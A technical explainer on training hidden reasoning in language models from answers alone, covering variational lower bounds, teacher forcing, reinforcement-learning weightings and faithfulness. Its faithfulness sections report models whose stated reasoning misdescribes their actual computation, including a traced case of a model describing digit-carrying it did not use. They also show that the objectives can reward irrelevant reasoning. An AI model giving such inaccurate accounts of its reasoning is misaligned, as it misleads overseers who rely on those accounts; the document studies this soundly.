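# Training hidden reasoning in language models from answers alone: variational lower bounds, teacher forcing and tests of faithfulness

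## Reasoning as an unobserved variable

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question, and these steps often raise accuracy on mathematics, programming and science problems. The direct way to teach a model to do this is to train it to imitate worked solutions. Another family of methods uses only questions and their known answers. These methods treat the reasoning in between as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the data do not record, and adjust the model so that the known answers become more probable. The idea is older than large language models. In *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) trace its use in language processing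 to word alignment for machine translation and to topic models.

These methods train on outcome data, which are pairs of a question and a reference answer (the known answer), or more loosely an input and what followed it, with no reasoning in between. A reasoning annotation is a worked solution, written by a person or another model, that serves as a training target. Hidden reasoning is what the model produces between question and answer. It is called hidden because the training data do not contain it, though a user may well be able to read it.

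Hidden reasoning can be a written trace of ordinary text tokens or a series of continuous states, which are vectors that the model never turns into text. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes the usual method for reasoning in continuous states. In ordinary generation, the model computes a vector at each position, converts it into probabilities over its vocabulary, picks a token and uses that token as its next input. In continuous reasoning, the model doesn't pick a token and instead uses the vector itself, or a projection of it, as its next input. After some number of these steps, it returns to generating text. Some researchers think a vector can represent several candidate lines of reasoning at once because it isn't limited to one word, but this remains a hypothesis.

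### Why train without reasoning annotations

Long, curated reasoning traces are expensive to collect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, list this cost among the drawbacks of training by imitation, and add that a model fitted to a fixed set of traces may generalise poorly or lose skills it had before. Questions with known answers are easier to obtain, for example from an answer key or a script that generates arithmetic puzzles. Korman (2026) starts from this imbalance in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, observing that question-answer pairs are often abundant where reasoning traces are scarce.

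Most text includes none of the reasoning behind it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed outcome of a much longer thought process. One example is a web tutorial on principal component analysis, a technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. The tutorial says that readers must first subtract the mean from the data but gives little reason. When Ruan and colleagues prompted another model to fill the gap, it generated the explanation that, without the subtraction, the computed variance partly reflects where the data lie instead of how they spread.

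Recordings of conversations likewise contain what each person said but not what they thought while listening. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built the spoken-dialogue model FLAIR, note in *The Silent Thought* that earlier attempts to make speech models reason while listening often needed elaborate procedures to construct reasoning datasets. Written reasoning is also poorly suited to live speech because the user may stop talking at any moment, leaving the model halfway through a sentence of its reasoning.

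For continuous states the difficulty is one of principle, because nobody can write down the correct several thousand numbers for step three of an argument the way a teacher can write out a long division. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that continuous states have no observable ground truth. Researchers can construct targets from annotations, as in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026), where each state represents a group of tokens from a written solution, but this brings back the need for written solutions. Training on answers alone avoids that need, but *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* also points out that nothing then directly guarantees that the states correspond to meaningful steps.

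### Question, reasoning and answer

We write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the hidden reasoning and $y$ for the answer. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these roles with a story in which a cat is hungry ($x$), eats a mouse ($z$) and is then sleepy, not hungry ($y$). The data contain only $x$ and $y$, and many different values of $z$ would connect them, some better than others.

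A model that reasons before answering defines two probabilities. The prior, $p(z\mid x)$, is the probability that the model produces the reasoning $z$ when its only input is the question. The answer probability, $p(y\mid x,z)$, is the probability that it then gives the answer $y$. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible piece of reasoning yields the marginal likelihood:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

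This is the probability that the model reaches the reference answer through any chain of reasoning, and it is what training should increase. Zhou and colleagues distinguish it from the probability the model would assign to $y$ if it had to answer immediately, which involves no average over chains of reasoning.

With continuous states, the sum becomes an integral and $p(z\mid x)$ becomes a density. A model that feeds its own vector straight back in produces exactly one sequence of states per question, so its prior has no spread and there is nothing to average over. Designers who want a spread of possible sequences add randomness. In *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), for instance, a small sampling module draws each state, and the number of states also varies, down to zero for a question that needs no thought. This kind of randomness has a practical advantage over random text. If each state is a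 mean plus scaled noise, as in the Gaussian models that Kim and colleagues describe, a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the mean affects the answer. The same calculation fails for text because changing one word to another is a discrete jump.

Nobody can compute the sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ traces of exactly 100 tokens, and actual traces can run to thousands of tokens. Kim and colleagues point out that if an unobserved variable takes only a handful of values, they can be enumerated. Text has far too many possible values for that, and for continuous variables inside a neural network the integral generally has no usable formula.

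Sampling solves part of the problem. Averaging $p(y\mid x,z)$ over traces drawn from the prior gives an unbiased estimate of $p(y\mid x)$. But if only one trace in ten thousand leads to the reference answer, a few dozen samples will usually miss it. Training also uses the logarithm of the probability, which turns a product over examples into a sum, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that samples therefore do not give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, the direction in which to change the model's parameters.

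It would help to know which reasoning deserves the credit for an answer. Bayes' rule gives the true posterior, the distribution over reasoning once the answer is known:

$$p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Zhou and colleagues read this as reweighting each trace's prior probability by how likely the trace makes the answer, with the denominator rescaling the total to one. But the denominator is the same sum that is impossible to compute. Hu and colleagues add that it is easy to score a given trace but hard to draw one from the true posterior. A language model writes from left to right, and to choose even the first word with the right probability, it would need to account for how all the possible continuations end.

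### Deriving the evidence lower bound

The standard remedy is variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with an approximation $q(z\mid x,y)$ and the marginal likelihood with a quantity that one can estimate. The approximation is an answer-conditioned posterior, meaning a distribution over reasoning given both the question and the reference answer. It is typically a neural network and is used only during training.

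The derivation starts from the marginal likelihood and multiplies and divides each term by $q$, which changes nothing but turns the sum into an average over reasoning drawn from $q$:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log\sum_z q(z\mid x,y)\,\frac{p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,y)}$$

Next comes Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its curve bends downwards, and for such functions the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The numbers 0.1 and 0.9 show it: their average is 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.693, while their logarithms average −1.204. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

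$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_z q(z\mid x,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,y)}$$

The last step splits the logarithm of the fraction into two pieces:

$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)}_{\text{divergence from the prior}}$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, "evidence" being an old name for the marginal likelihood. $\mathbb{E}_q$ denotes an average over reasoning drawn from $q$. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

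$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. Wu and colleagues derive the bound in the same conditional form, with the user's speech as $x$ and the assistant's reply as $y$.

The reconstruction term rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer probable. Alone, it would favour any $z$ that leads to the answer, however contrived. The KL term penalises $q$ for relying on reasoning the model would hardly ever produce without the answer. It is large for such reasoning, and infinite if $q$ proposes something the prior rules out. This penalty matters because the model in use has neither the answer nor $q$, and must reason from its prior.

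The KL term pulls $q$ towards the prior and, if the prior is also being trained, pulls the prior towards $q$. In the text models that Kim and colleagues use to explain the method, the prior is often a fixed Gaussian, so only $q$ moves. In a reasoning model the prior is the model itself, so the term also trains the model to produce, from the question alone, the reasoning that $q$ produces when given the answer. Wu and colleagues emphasise this second effect, which they describe as approximating the helper's hindsight.

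How much does the inequality give away? Kim and colleagues derive the gap exactly:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{ELBO}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y)\big)$$

The divergence in this equation is from $q$ to the true posterior, whereas the one in the ELBO is from $q$ to the prior. The bound is exact if $q$ equals the true posterior.

Another option is to sample the reasoning from the prior instead of a separate $q$. The KL term in the ELBO then vanishes, leaving the average of $\log p(y\mid x,z)$ over the model's own reasoning. Tang and colleagues call this Jensen's lower bound (Jensen bound for short). They chose it because training a second large model as $q$ takes a lot of compute. The resulting bound is looser, which they partly correct by averaging over several traces inside the logarithm.

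### A worked example with two traces

Suppose a model can produce only two traces for some question. Trace A is a shortcut that the model takes nine times in ten and that rarely leads to the correct answer. Trace B is a careful derivation that the model produces the remaining one time in ten.

| | Prior $p(z\mid x)$ | Probability of the reference answer $p(y\mid x,z)$ | Product | True posterior |
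|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Trace B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The products add up to a marginal likelihood of 0.18, whose natural logarithm is −1.715. Dividing each product by 0.18 gives the true posterior, which is 0.5 for each trace. The two traces are equally likely given the reference answer because B is nine times as likely as A to produce that answer, but the model uses B a ninth as often.

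The ELBO depends on where the reasoning comes from:

| Source of the reasoning | Reconstruction | KL from the prior | ELBO | Shortfall from −1.715 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (0.9 / 0.1) | −2.083 | 0 | −2.083 | 0.368 |
| The true posterior (0.5 / 0.5) | −1.204 | 0.511 | −1.715 | 0 |
| Always trace B (0 / 1) | −0.105 | 2.303 | −2.408 | 0.693 |

In the first row the calculation is $0.9\log 0.1+0.1\log 0.9=-2.083$, which is the Jensen bound. It is loose because trace A has most of the weight in the average and the logarithm of its low answer probability is a large negative number. Sampling from the true posterior recovers the exact value. Perhaps surprisingly, a helper that always proposes the good trace (last row) has by far the best reconstruction term but the worst bound, because the model itself would generate that trace only one time in ten.

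The posterior also gives a target for training. If the model learned to produce the traces in the posterior's proportions, half and half, and the probability of the answer given each trace stayed the same, its chance of giving the reference answer would rise from 0.18 to 0.5. The posterior recalculated from there would put 0.9 on trace B, and another round of training would raise the chance to 0.82. The model would shift toward B because of the answers alone, without anyone labelling B as the better argument.

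### Teacher forcing

Both terms of the bound require many probability calculations, which teacher forcing makes practical. The term comes from the training of recurrent neural networks. When a model generates a sequence, each step depends on its own previous output, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later. Teacher forcing instead gives the model the correct preceding sequence at every position during training. For text, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the true tokens before it.

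Teacher forcing trains a model only to continue correct sequences. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes how such a model meets unfamiliar inputs once it runs on its own output, so small errors can compound. Letting the model run on its own output throughout training removes this mismatch but gives very noisy gradients early on, when its predictions are close to random. Scheduled sampling is a compromise that gradually replaces the correct inputs with the model's own output during training.

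In the training of hidden reasoning, teacher forcing does two separate jobs, and the literature uses the one name for both. The simpler job is to score a reference answer. Given a question and some reasoning, the training program appends the reference answer and computes

$$\log p(y\mid x,z)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Because the whole answer is available in advance, the model can process all of its positions in parallel, in a single forward pass. This is how Tang and colleagues evaluate each sampled trace. The model does not have to write an answer, and no one has to judge whether one answer matches another, so the procedure works for a three-page proof as well as for a number. The score is also graded: in the example above, trace A earns −2.303 and trace B −0.105, where an attempt marked right or wrong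 would show the difference only over repeated tries. The written trace still costs as much as before, since the model has to produce it token by token.

The other job is to supply hidden states. Continuous reasoning is slow to train because each state depends on the one before it, so the model must compute the states in sequence and then backpropagate through every step. If all the states were available beforehand, every position could train at the same time. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) computes them from target reasoning sequences, so it needs annotations. When there are no annotations, a helper model can produce the states. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) uses a teacher model that processes the whole training text in parallel and provides a state for every position. FLAIR's helper takes the complete dialogue,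 including the reply, as input.

A reference answer is real data, so scoring it involves no guess about the correct sequence. A helper's states are themselves a guess, and they are "correct" only in the sense that the helper produced them. The helper is also absent when the model is in use, so the model must then rely on its own states. To limit this mismatch between training and use, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* adds a term to the training objective that keeps the model's own states close to those of the helper, which it calls the teacher, and drops the teacher for the last tenth of training.

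### Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward

The main alternative for outcome data is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, a score that an automatic procedure computes by checking the model's answer, for example against the reference answer. The model writes a trace and an answer, and training raises the probability of attempts that score well. This needs no annotations either. It does need many attempts per question, and Korman points out that the model may learn nothing from them. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares attempts within a group, provides no training signal when all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed. The method also needs answers that a program can check. Tang and colleagues call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answers, and their standard example is long mathematical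 proofs.

### Faithfulness, readability and correctness

A model may learn to give the reference answer after some reasoning without using that reasoning to reach it. Hidden reasoning is faithful if it produces the answer, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer in the way the new reasoning implies. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem in which a right triangle has legs of 5 and 12 cm, and the trace finds a hypotenuse of 13 and a perimeter of 30. If someone edits the 13 to 15 before the model adds up the sides, a model that relies on the trace should now answer 32. An answer of 30 would suggest that the number did not come from the trace, and an answer of 7 would show only that the edit had disrupted something.

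Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would make a difference. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, which excludes justifications composed after the fact. The reasoning must be complete, meaning that it includes every factor critical to the answer, though not necessarily every internal computation. It must also be sound, meaning that it follows proper standards of inference. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws faithfulness as a path on which the question influences the reasoning and the reasoning influences the answer. This helps explain why a trace's ability to predict the answer is weak evidence of faithfulness. A trace that ends in "so the perimeter is 30" predicts the answer perfectly, even if the model worked the answer out directly from the question and would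 have given it after any trace.

Readability and faithfulness are separate properties. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that reasoning text can be plausible without being faithful, including experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined an approximate lookup with other addition features, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. The description was clear and the answer was correct, but the description left out much of the computation. Conversely, continuous states are unreadable without special tools but may still completely determine the answer.

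Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If a trace adds 5, 12 and 13, gets 32, and the model answers 32 for that reason, the reasoning is faithful but wrong. Barez and colleagues describe the reverse, a trace that computes the hypotenuse as 16 and then uses 13 without comment. The final answer is right, but the written steps would not have led to it. Their treatment of soundness seems slightly inconsistent, since they list it among conditions that are jointly necessary but concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. It seems cleaner to leave correctness out of the definition of faithfulness.

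The marginal likelihood does not show whether the reasoning is faithful. Its answer term, $p(y\mid x,z)$, conditions on the question $x$ as well as the reasoning $z$, so a model can raise the probability of the reference answer using $x$ alone, without using $z$. Statisticians call this posterior collapse.

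## What the lower bound guarantees, and how it relates to reinforcement learning

Whether raising the ELBO helps depends on how far it is below the log marginal likelihood and on whether raising it also raises that likelihood.

### The gap identity

The earlier formula for the gap follows from Bayes' rule, written as $p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)=p(z\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)$. The left-hand side appears inside the ELBO, so the right-hand side can replace it:

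$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,y)}\right]=\log p(y\mid x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y)\big)$$

The term $\log p(y\mid x)$ does not depend on $z$, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and the remaining term is minus a KL divergence. For a fixed model, the ELBO therefore rises only when $q$ moves closer to the true posterior. In the two-trace example, the divergence from the prior (0.9 and 0.1) to the true posterior (0.5 and 0.5) is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)=0.368$, which is the shortfall in the first row of the earlier table.

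The guarantee is weaker when the model is trained too, because a higher ELBO can come from a higher log-likelihood or from a smaller gap between the two. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) describes this as a trade-off in which training favours models whose posterior is easy to approximate, even if their likelihood is somewhat lower. The trade-off disappears if $q$ equals the true posterior before an update. The bound then starts equal to the log-likelihood and cannot exceed it afterwards, so the log-likelihood must rise by at least as much as the bound does. This is why the two rounds of training in the earlier example were certain to help.

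### Sampling from the prior

For the Jensen bound, where $q$ is the prior, the gap is the divergence from the prior to the true posterior. Tang and colleagues prove that the Jensen bound is a special case of the ELBO in its gradients too, since adding the ELBO's update for $q$ to its update for the model gives the Jensen bound's update. They also say the gap is zero when every trace the model could produce makes the reference answer equally probable, though they don't expect this to hold in practice. Under that condition, knowing the answer provides no information about which trace came before it.

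Because of this gap, an update can raise the bound while making the reference answer less likely. Suppose an update to the two-trace model leaves it with a 0.15 chance of the reference answer after either trace. The Jensen bound is now exact and rises from −2.083 to $\log 0.15=-1.897$, but the probability of the reference answer falls from 0.18 to 0.15. The bound rises because, before the update, the logarithm heavily penalised trace A's low answer probability. If any trace gives the reference answer zero probability, the whole bound is minus infinity.

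### Averaging over several traces

Burda and colleagues tighten the bound by drawing $K$ samples and averaging them before taking the logarithm. For hidden reasoning, the multi-sample bound is

$$\mathcal{L}_K=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim q}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{p(y\mid x,z_k)\,p(z_k\mid x)}{q(z_k\mid x,y)}\right]$$

Each fraction is an importance weight, which corrects for drawing the trace from $q$ instead of the prior. With one sample, the bound is the ordinary ELBO. If $q$ is the prior, the weight is $p(y\mid x,z_k)$.

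Each weight has expected value $p(y\mid x)$, the marginal likelihood, so Jensen's inequality again makes $\mathcal{L}_K$ a lower bound. The inequality also shows that a second sample cannot loosen the bound, because the logarithm of the average of two weights is at least the average of their logarithms, which has expected value $\mathcal{L}_1$. Burda and colleagues apply this argument to random subsets of the samples to prove that $\mathcal{L}_K\le\mathcal{L}_{K+1}\le\log p(y\mid x)$ for every $K$.

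With two traces drawn from the prior in the example, both are A with probability 0.81, one is A and the other B with probability 0.18, and both are B with probability 0.01. The average answer probabilities in these cases are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so

$$\mathcal{L}_2=0.81\log0.1+0.18\log0.5+0.01\log0.9=-1.991$$

| Traces in each average | Bound | Shortfall from −1.715 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.083 | 0.368 |
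| 2 | −1.991 | 0.276 |
| 4 | −1.897 | 0.182 |
| 8 | −1.820 | 0.105 |
| Limit | −1.715 | 0 |

Eight traces are enough to correct the mistaken ranking above. The original model now scores −1.820, higher than the model that reaches the reference answer with probability 0.15 after either trace, which still scores −1.897.

For the bound to converge to the exact value, Burda and colleagues require the importance weights to be bounded. The helper that always proposes trace B violates this condition. Every sampled weight is $0.9\times0.1/1=0.09$, and the bound stays at −2.408 however many samples the program draws, because trace A's contribution never enters the average. More samples can make up for a $q$ that proposes some traces too rarely, but not for one that never proposes them.

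### The cost in gradient variance

A tighter bound can be harder to optimise. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) studies the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of its expected value divided by its standard deviation. For large $K$, this ratio grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$ for the model's parameters but falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ for the parameters of $q$. As the number of samples increases, the bound approaches the log-likelihood whatever $q$ is, so the choice of $q$ matters less and the expected gradient for its parameters shrinks to zero faster than the noise does.

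Rainforth and colleagues confirmed this on a Gaussian model with a 20-dimensional hidden variable, for which they could calculate the best parameters exactly. At large $K$, the estimated gradient for a parameter of $q$ was about as likely to be positive as negative. Averaging several independent estimates of the bound, instead of putting more samples inside one logarithm, improves the signal-to-noise ratio for both sets of parameters. Their theorem covers gradients that pass through the sampled values, which is possible with continuous Gaussian states but not with text.

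Tang and colleagues point out a related problem with written traces. The multi-sample objective gives every trace in a group the same score, the logarithm of their average answer probability. A useless trace therefore gets credit for a good one in the same group, and the variance tends to rise with group size. They reduce the variance by subtracting from each trace's score the score the group would have had without that trace.

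A separate $q$ adds noise because the importance weight of a written trace is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the model assigns each of 2,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than $q$ does, the product is about 440 million, and one trace can outweigh the rest of its group. Zhou and colleagues replace the product with its geometric mean per token, which would be 1.01 here. This lowers the variance but introduces some bias, so the updates no longer follow the exact gradient of the bound.

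### Reinforcement learning as a pull towards the posterior

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward maximises expected accuracy, and its usual derivation involves no posterior at all. Zhou and colleagues show that it nevertheless moves the prior towards the true posterior. Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. If only the reference answer counts as correct, $P$ is the marginal likelihood $p(y\mid x)$. The part of the gradient that changes the reasoning is

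$$\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla p(z\mid x)=P\;\mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid x,y)}\big[\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\big]=-P\;\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first equality uses $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ and then Bayes' rule, which turns $p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)$ into $P$ times the posterior. The second equality holds the posterior fixed during the update. An update therefore reduces the divergence from the posterior to the prior, but the gradient for each question is multiplied by the model's accuracy on that question.

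Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same form. A model generates many attempts, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as if they were reasoning annotations. The weight is the accuracy of whichever model generated the attempts. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group, which is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ for right-or-wrong rewards. This changes the weight from $P$ to $\sqrt{P/(1-P)}$. Maximising $\log P$ divides the gradient by $P$, so the weight becomes 1.

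| Objective | Weight | At $P=0.18$ | At $P=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Binary-reward RL, rejection sampling | $P$ | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{P/(1-P)}$ | 0.47 | 3 |

Expected accuracy thus gives the easier question five times the weight of the harder one, and GRPO gives it 6.4 times. Between two hard questions, GRPO's weights differ less than those of expected accuracy. A question with an accuracy of 0.18 gets 4.7 times the weight of one with an accuracy of 0.01 under GRPO, and 18 times under expected accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call the overall pattern a bias towards easier questions.

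The weights alone overstate the bias toward easy questions, because the gradient they multiply is itself smaller on those questions. A model that is nearly always right has a posterior close to its prior, so it has little to learn. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the gradient as a contrast between the average successful and the average failed attempt. The multiplier on that contrast is the weight in the table times $1-P$. For the questions at 0.18 and 0.9, it is 0.148 and 0.09 under expected accuracy, 0.38 and 0.3 under GRPO, and 0.82 and 0.1 under log-likelihood. If the contrasts are of similar size, even ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes expected accuracy, gives slightly more weight to the harder of these two questions. It gives far too little weight to questions the model almost never solves. At $P=0.01$ its multiplier is 0.0099,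 compared with 0.99 for log-likelihood.

The weighting of rejection sampling also depends on how the program combines correct attempts. If it makes 100 attempts per question and pools the correct ones, it will keep about 90 traces from the easier question and 18 from the harder one, which gives Zhou and colleagues' weight of $P$. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) find that averaging over the correct attempts within each question before combining questions approximately maximises $\log P$, so the bias largely disappears.

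### Maximising likelihood in 2026

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this kind of averaging into a general method, MaxRL. It starts from a series for the logarithm:

$$\log P=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-P)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-P)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail, so $1-(1-P)^k$ is pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds. The gradient of $\log P$ is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the pass@1 term. MaxRL makes $N$ attempts and averages the gradient over the successful ones, which gives an unbiased gradient for the first $N$ terms of the series. Extra attempts move its objective closer to the log-likelihood, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise. Unlike the ELBO, the shortened series is an upper bound on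 the log-likelihood, and it gets closer as terms are added. At $P=0.18$, one term gives −0.82 and two give −1.156, while $\log P$ is about −1.715.

With finitely many attempts, the weights aren't equal. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, calculate the weight as $1-(1-P)^N$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts. With 16 attempts, the weight is 0.96 at $P=0.18$ but only 0.15 at $P=0.01$.

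One of the MaxRL experiments is on classifying ImageNet photographs, where exact likelihood training is possible. MaxRL with enough attempts closely followed exact training, while REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm, made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy. MaxRL also outperformed RLOO, a method that maximises plain expected accuracy, on a maze task with a million training mazes, even though MaxRL used 4 attempts per maze and RLOO used 128.

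The main test on language models used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics questions. MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's on four benchmarks. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was also higher than that of both the GRPO model and the original model. During training, MaxRL found at least one correct attempt for a larger share of the questions than GRPO did. These results support the predicted benefit on hard questions, though some of the evidence is indirect. Pass@k at large $k$ is sensitive to hard questions because the model already solves the easy ones within a few attempts.

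They do not show that equal weighting is best. Decugis and colleagues varied how much training emphasized difficult questions in models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Pass@100 was highest when training concentrated on questions with success rates between 0.25 and 0.4. This setting lies between expected accuracy, which concentrates on success rates around 0.5, and log-likelihood, which gives questions more emphasis the closer their success rate is to zero. *CurveRL* (2026) instead adapts the weights to the distribution of success rates in the data, and reports a better trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k than standard methods.

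*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a compromise. It studies a family of objectives that ranges from expected accuracy, through log-likelihood, to objectives that emphasise hard questions even more. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, expected accuracy scales the update from that attempt by 1/16, while MaxRL applies it at full strength. Objectives with a still stronger emphasis on hard questions amplify rare successes more, but also amplify their noise. Zheng concludes that the best choice depends on the evaluation metric, how readily each question's success rate responds to training, and the noise. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any rescaling to plain accuracy. They note that a sufficiently flexible model would maximise all these objectives by always answering correctly.

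The weighting of easy questions does not fully explain what reinforcement learning does to hard ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares models before and after such training and finds that success on hard questions rises on average. The drop in pass@$k$ at large $k$ comes from 2–3% of the questions that the base model could solve, on which success falls to zero. On these questions, the trained models converge on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, using a mathematical model in which different questions share solution strategies. In this model, once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some question. Zhou and colleagues' analysis leaves out this competition between questions because it treats each one separately.

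No weighting helps if the model never succeeds. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) estimates that the number of groups of attempts needed for one useful signal grows as the inverse of the success rate. With one success in a thousand attempts and 16 attempts per group, the model needs about 60 groups. Scoring the reference answer directly can avoid this wait, provided the score is the answer's log-probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that a reward equal to the answer's probability produces no learning when that probability starts near zero. A reasoning trace that raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million barely changes this reward, but it raises the log-probability by 6.9.

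### Probable answers and valid reasoning

The two-trace example described trace A as a shortcut and trace B as a careful derivation, but the calculations did not use those descriptions. Suppose B were instead a page of irrelevant algebra, after which the model recalled the answer from its training data, and all the probabilities stayed the same. The marginal likelihood, the bounds and every training update would also stay the same, so the model would learn to write irrelevant algebra. Closing the gap completely would not help, because the true posterior ranks traces by how probable they are and how probable they make the answer. A trace's validity matters only to the extent that it affects those two probabilities.

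Reinforcement learning on final answers pulls the prior towards the same posterior, so it shares this limitation. Putting more weight on hard questions could make it worse. When one attempt in sixteen succeeds, MaxRL trains at full strength on that trace, even if it reached the right answer only because two errors cancelled. The Jensen bound is also exact for a model whose answers don't depend on its reasoning at all.

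## Why a model can satisfy the objective and ignore its reasoning

Suppose both traces in the two-trace example led to the reference answer with probability 0.18. The model still writes trace A with probability 0.9 and trace B with probability 0.1, so its marginal likelihood is $0.9\times0.18+0.1\times0.18=0.18$, the same as before. But its reasoning no longer affects the answer, because swapping one trace for the other leaves the answer's probability unchanged. The table compares this inert model with the original one.

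| | Original model | Inert model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability after A / after B | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| True posterior (A / B) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Reconstruction under the true posterior | −1.204 | −1.715 |
| KL from the prior | 0.511 | 0 |
| ELBO with the true posterior | −1.715 | −1.715 |
| Jensen bound | −2.083 | −1.715 |

With an exact posterior, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood, so the two models have the same ELBO because their log-likelihoods are equal. The original model's reconstruction term is 0.511 higher than the inert model's because knowing the answer shifts its posterior towards trace B. Its KL term, which measures that shift, is also 0.511, and subtracting it cancels the difference. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting both terms, citing a finding by Alemi and colleagues that many models can have the same ELBO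 but divide it differently between the two.

The Jensen bound scores the inert model 0.368 higher than the original model, rather than scoring them equally. Averaging eight traces inside the logarithm narrows the gap to 0.105, but no number of traces reverses it, because the original model's score can only rise towards −1.715. The gap arises because the Jensen bound is exact only when every trace gives the reference answer the same probability. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLP* that a model can meet this condition by ignoring its reasoning or by writing the same reasoning every time.

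The inert model loses its lead once the original model reasons well enough. If training makes trace B more common, the original model becomes more likely than the inert one to give the reference answer once B's share passes 10%, but its Jensen bound overtakes the inert model's only at about 27%. Between those shares, the inert model has the higher bound even though it is less likely to give the reference answer.

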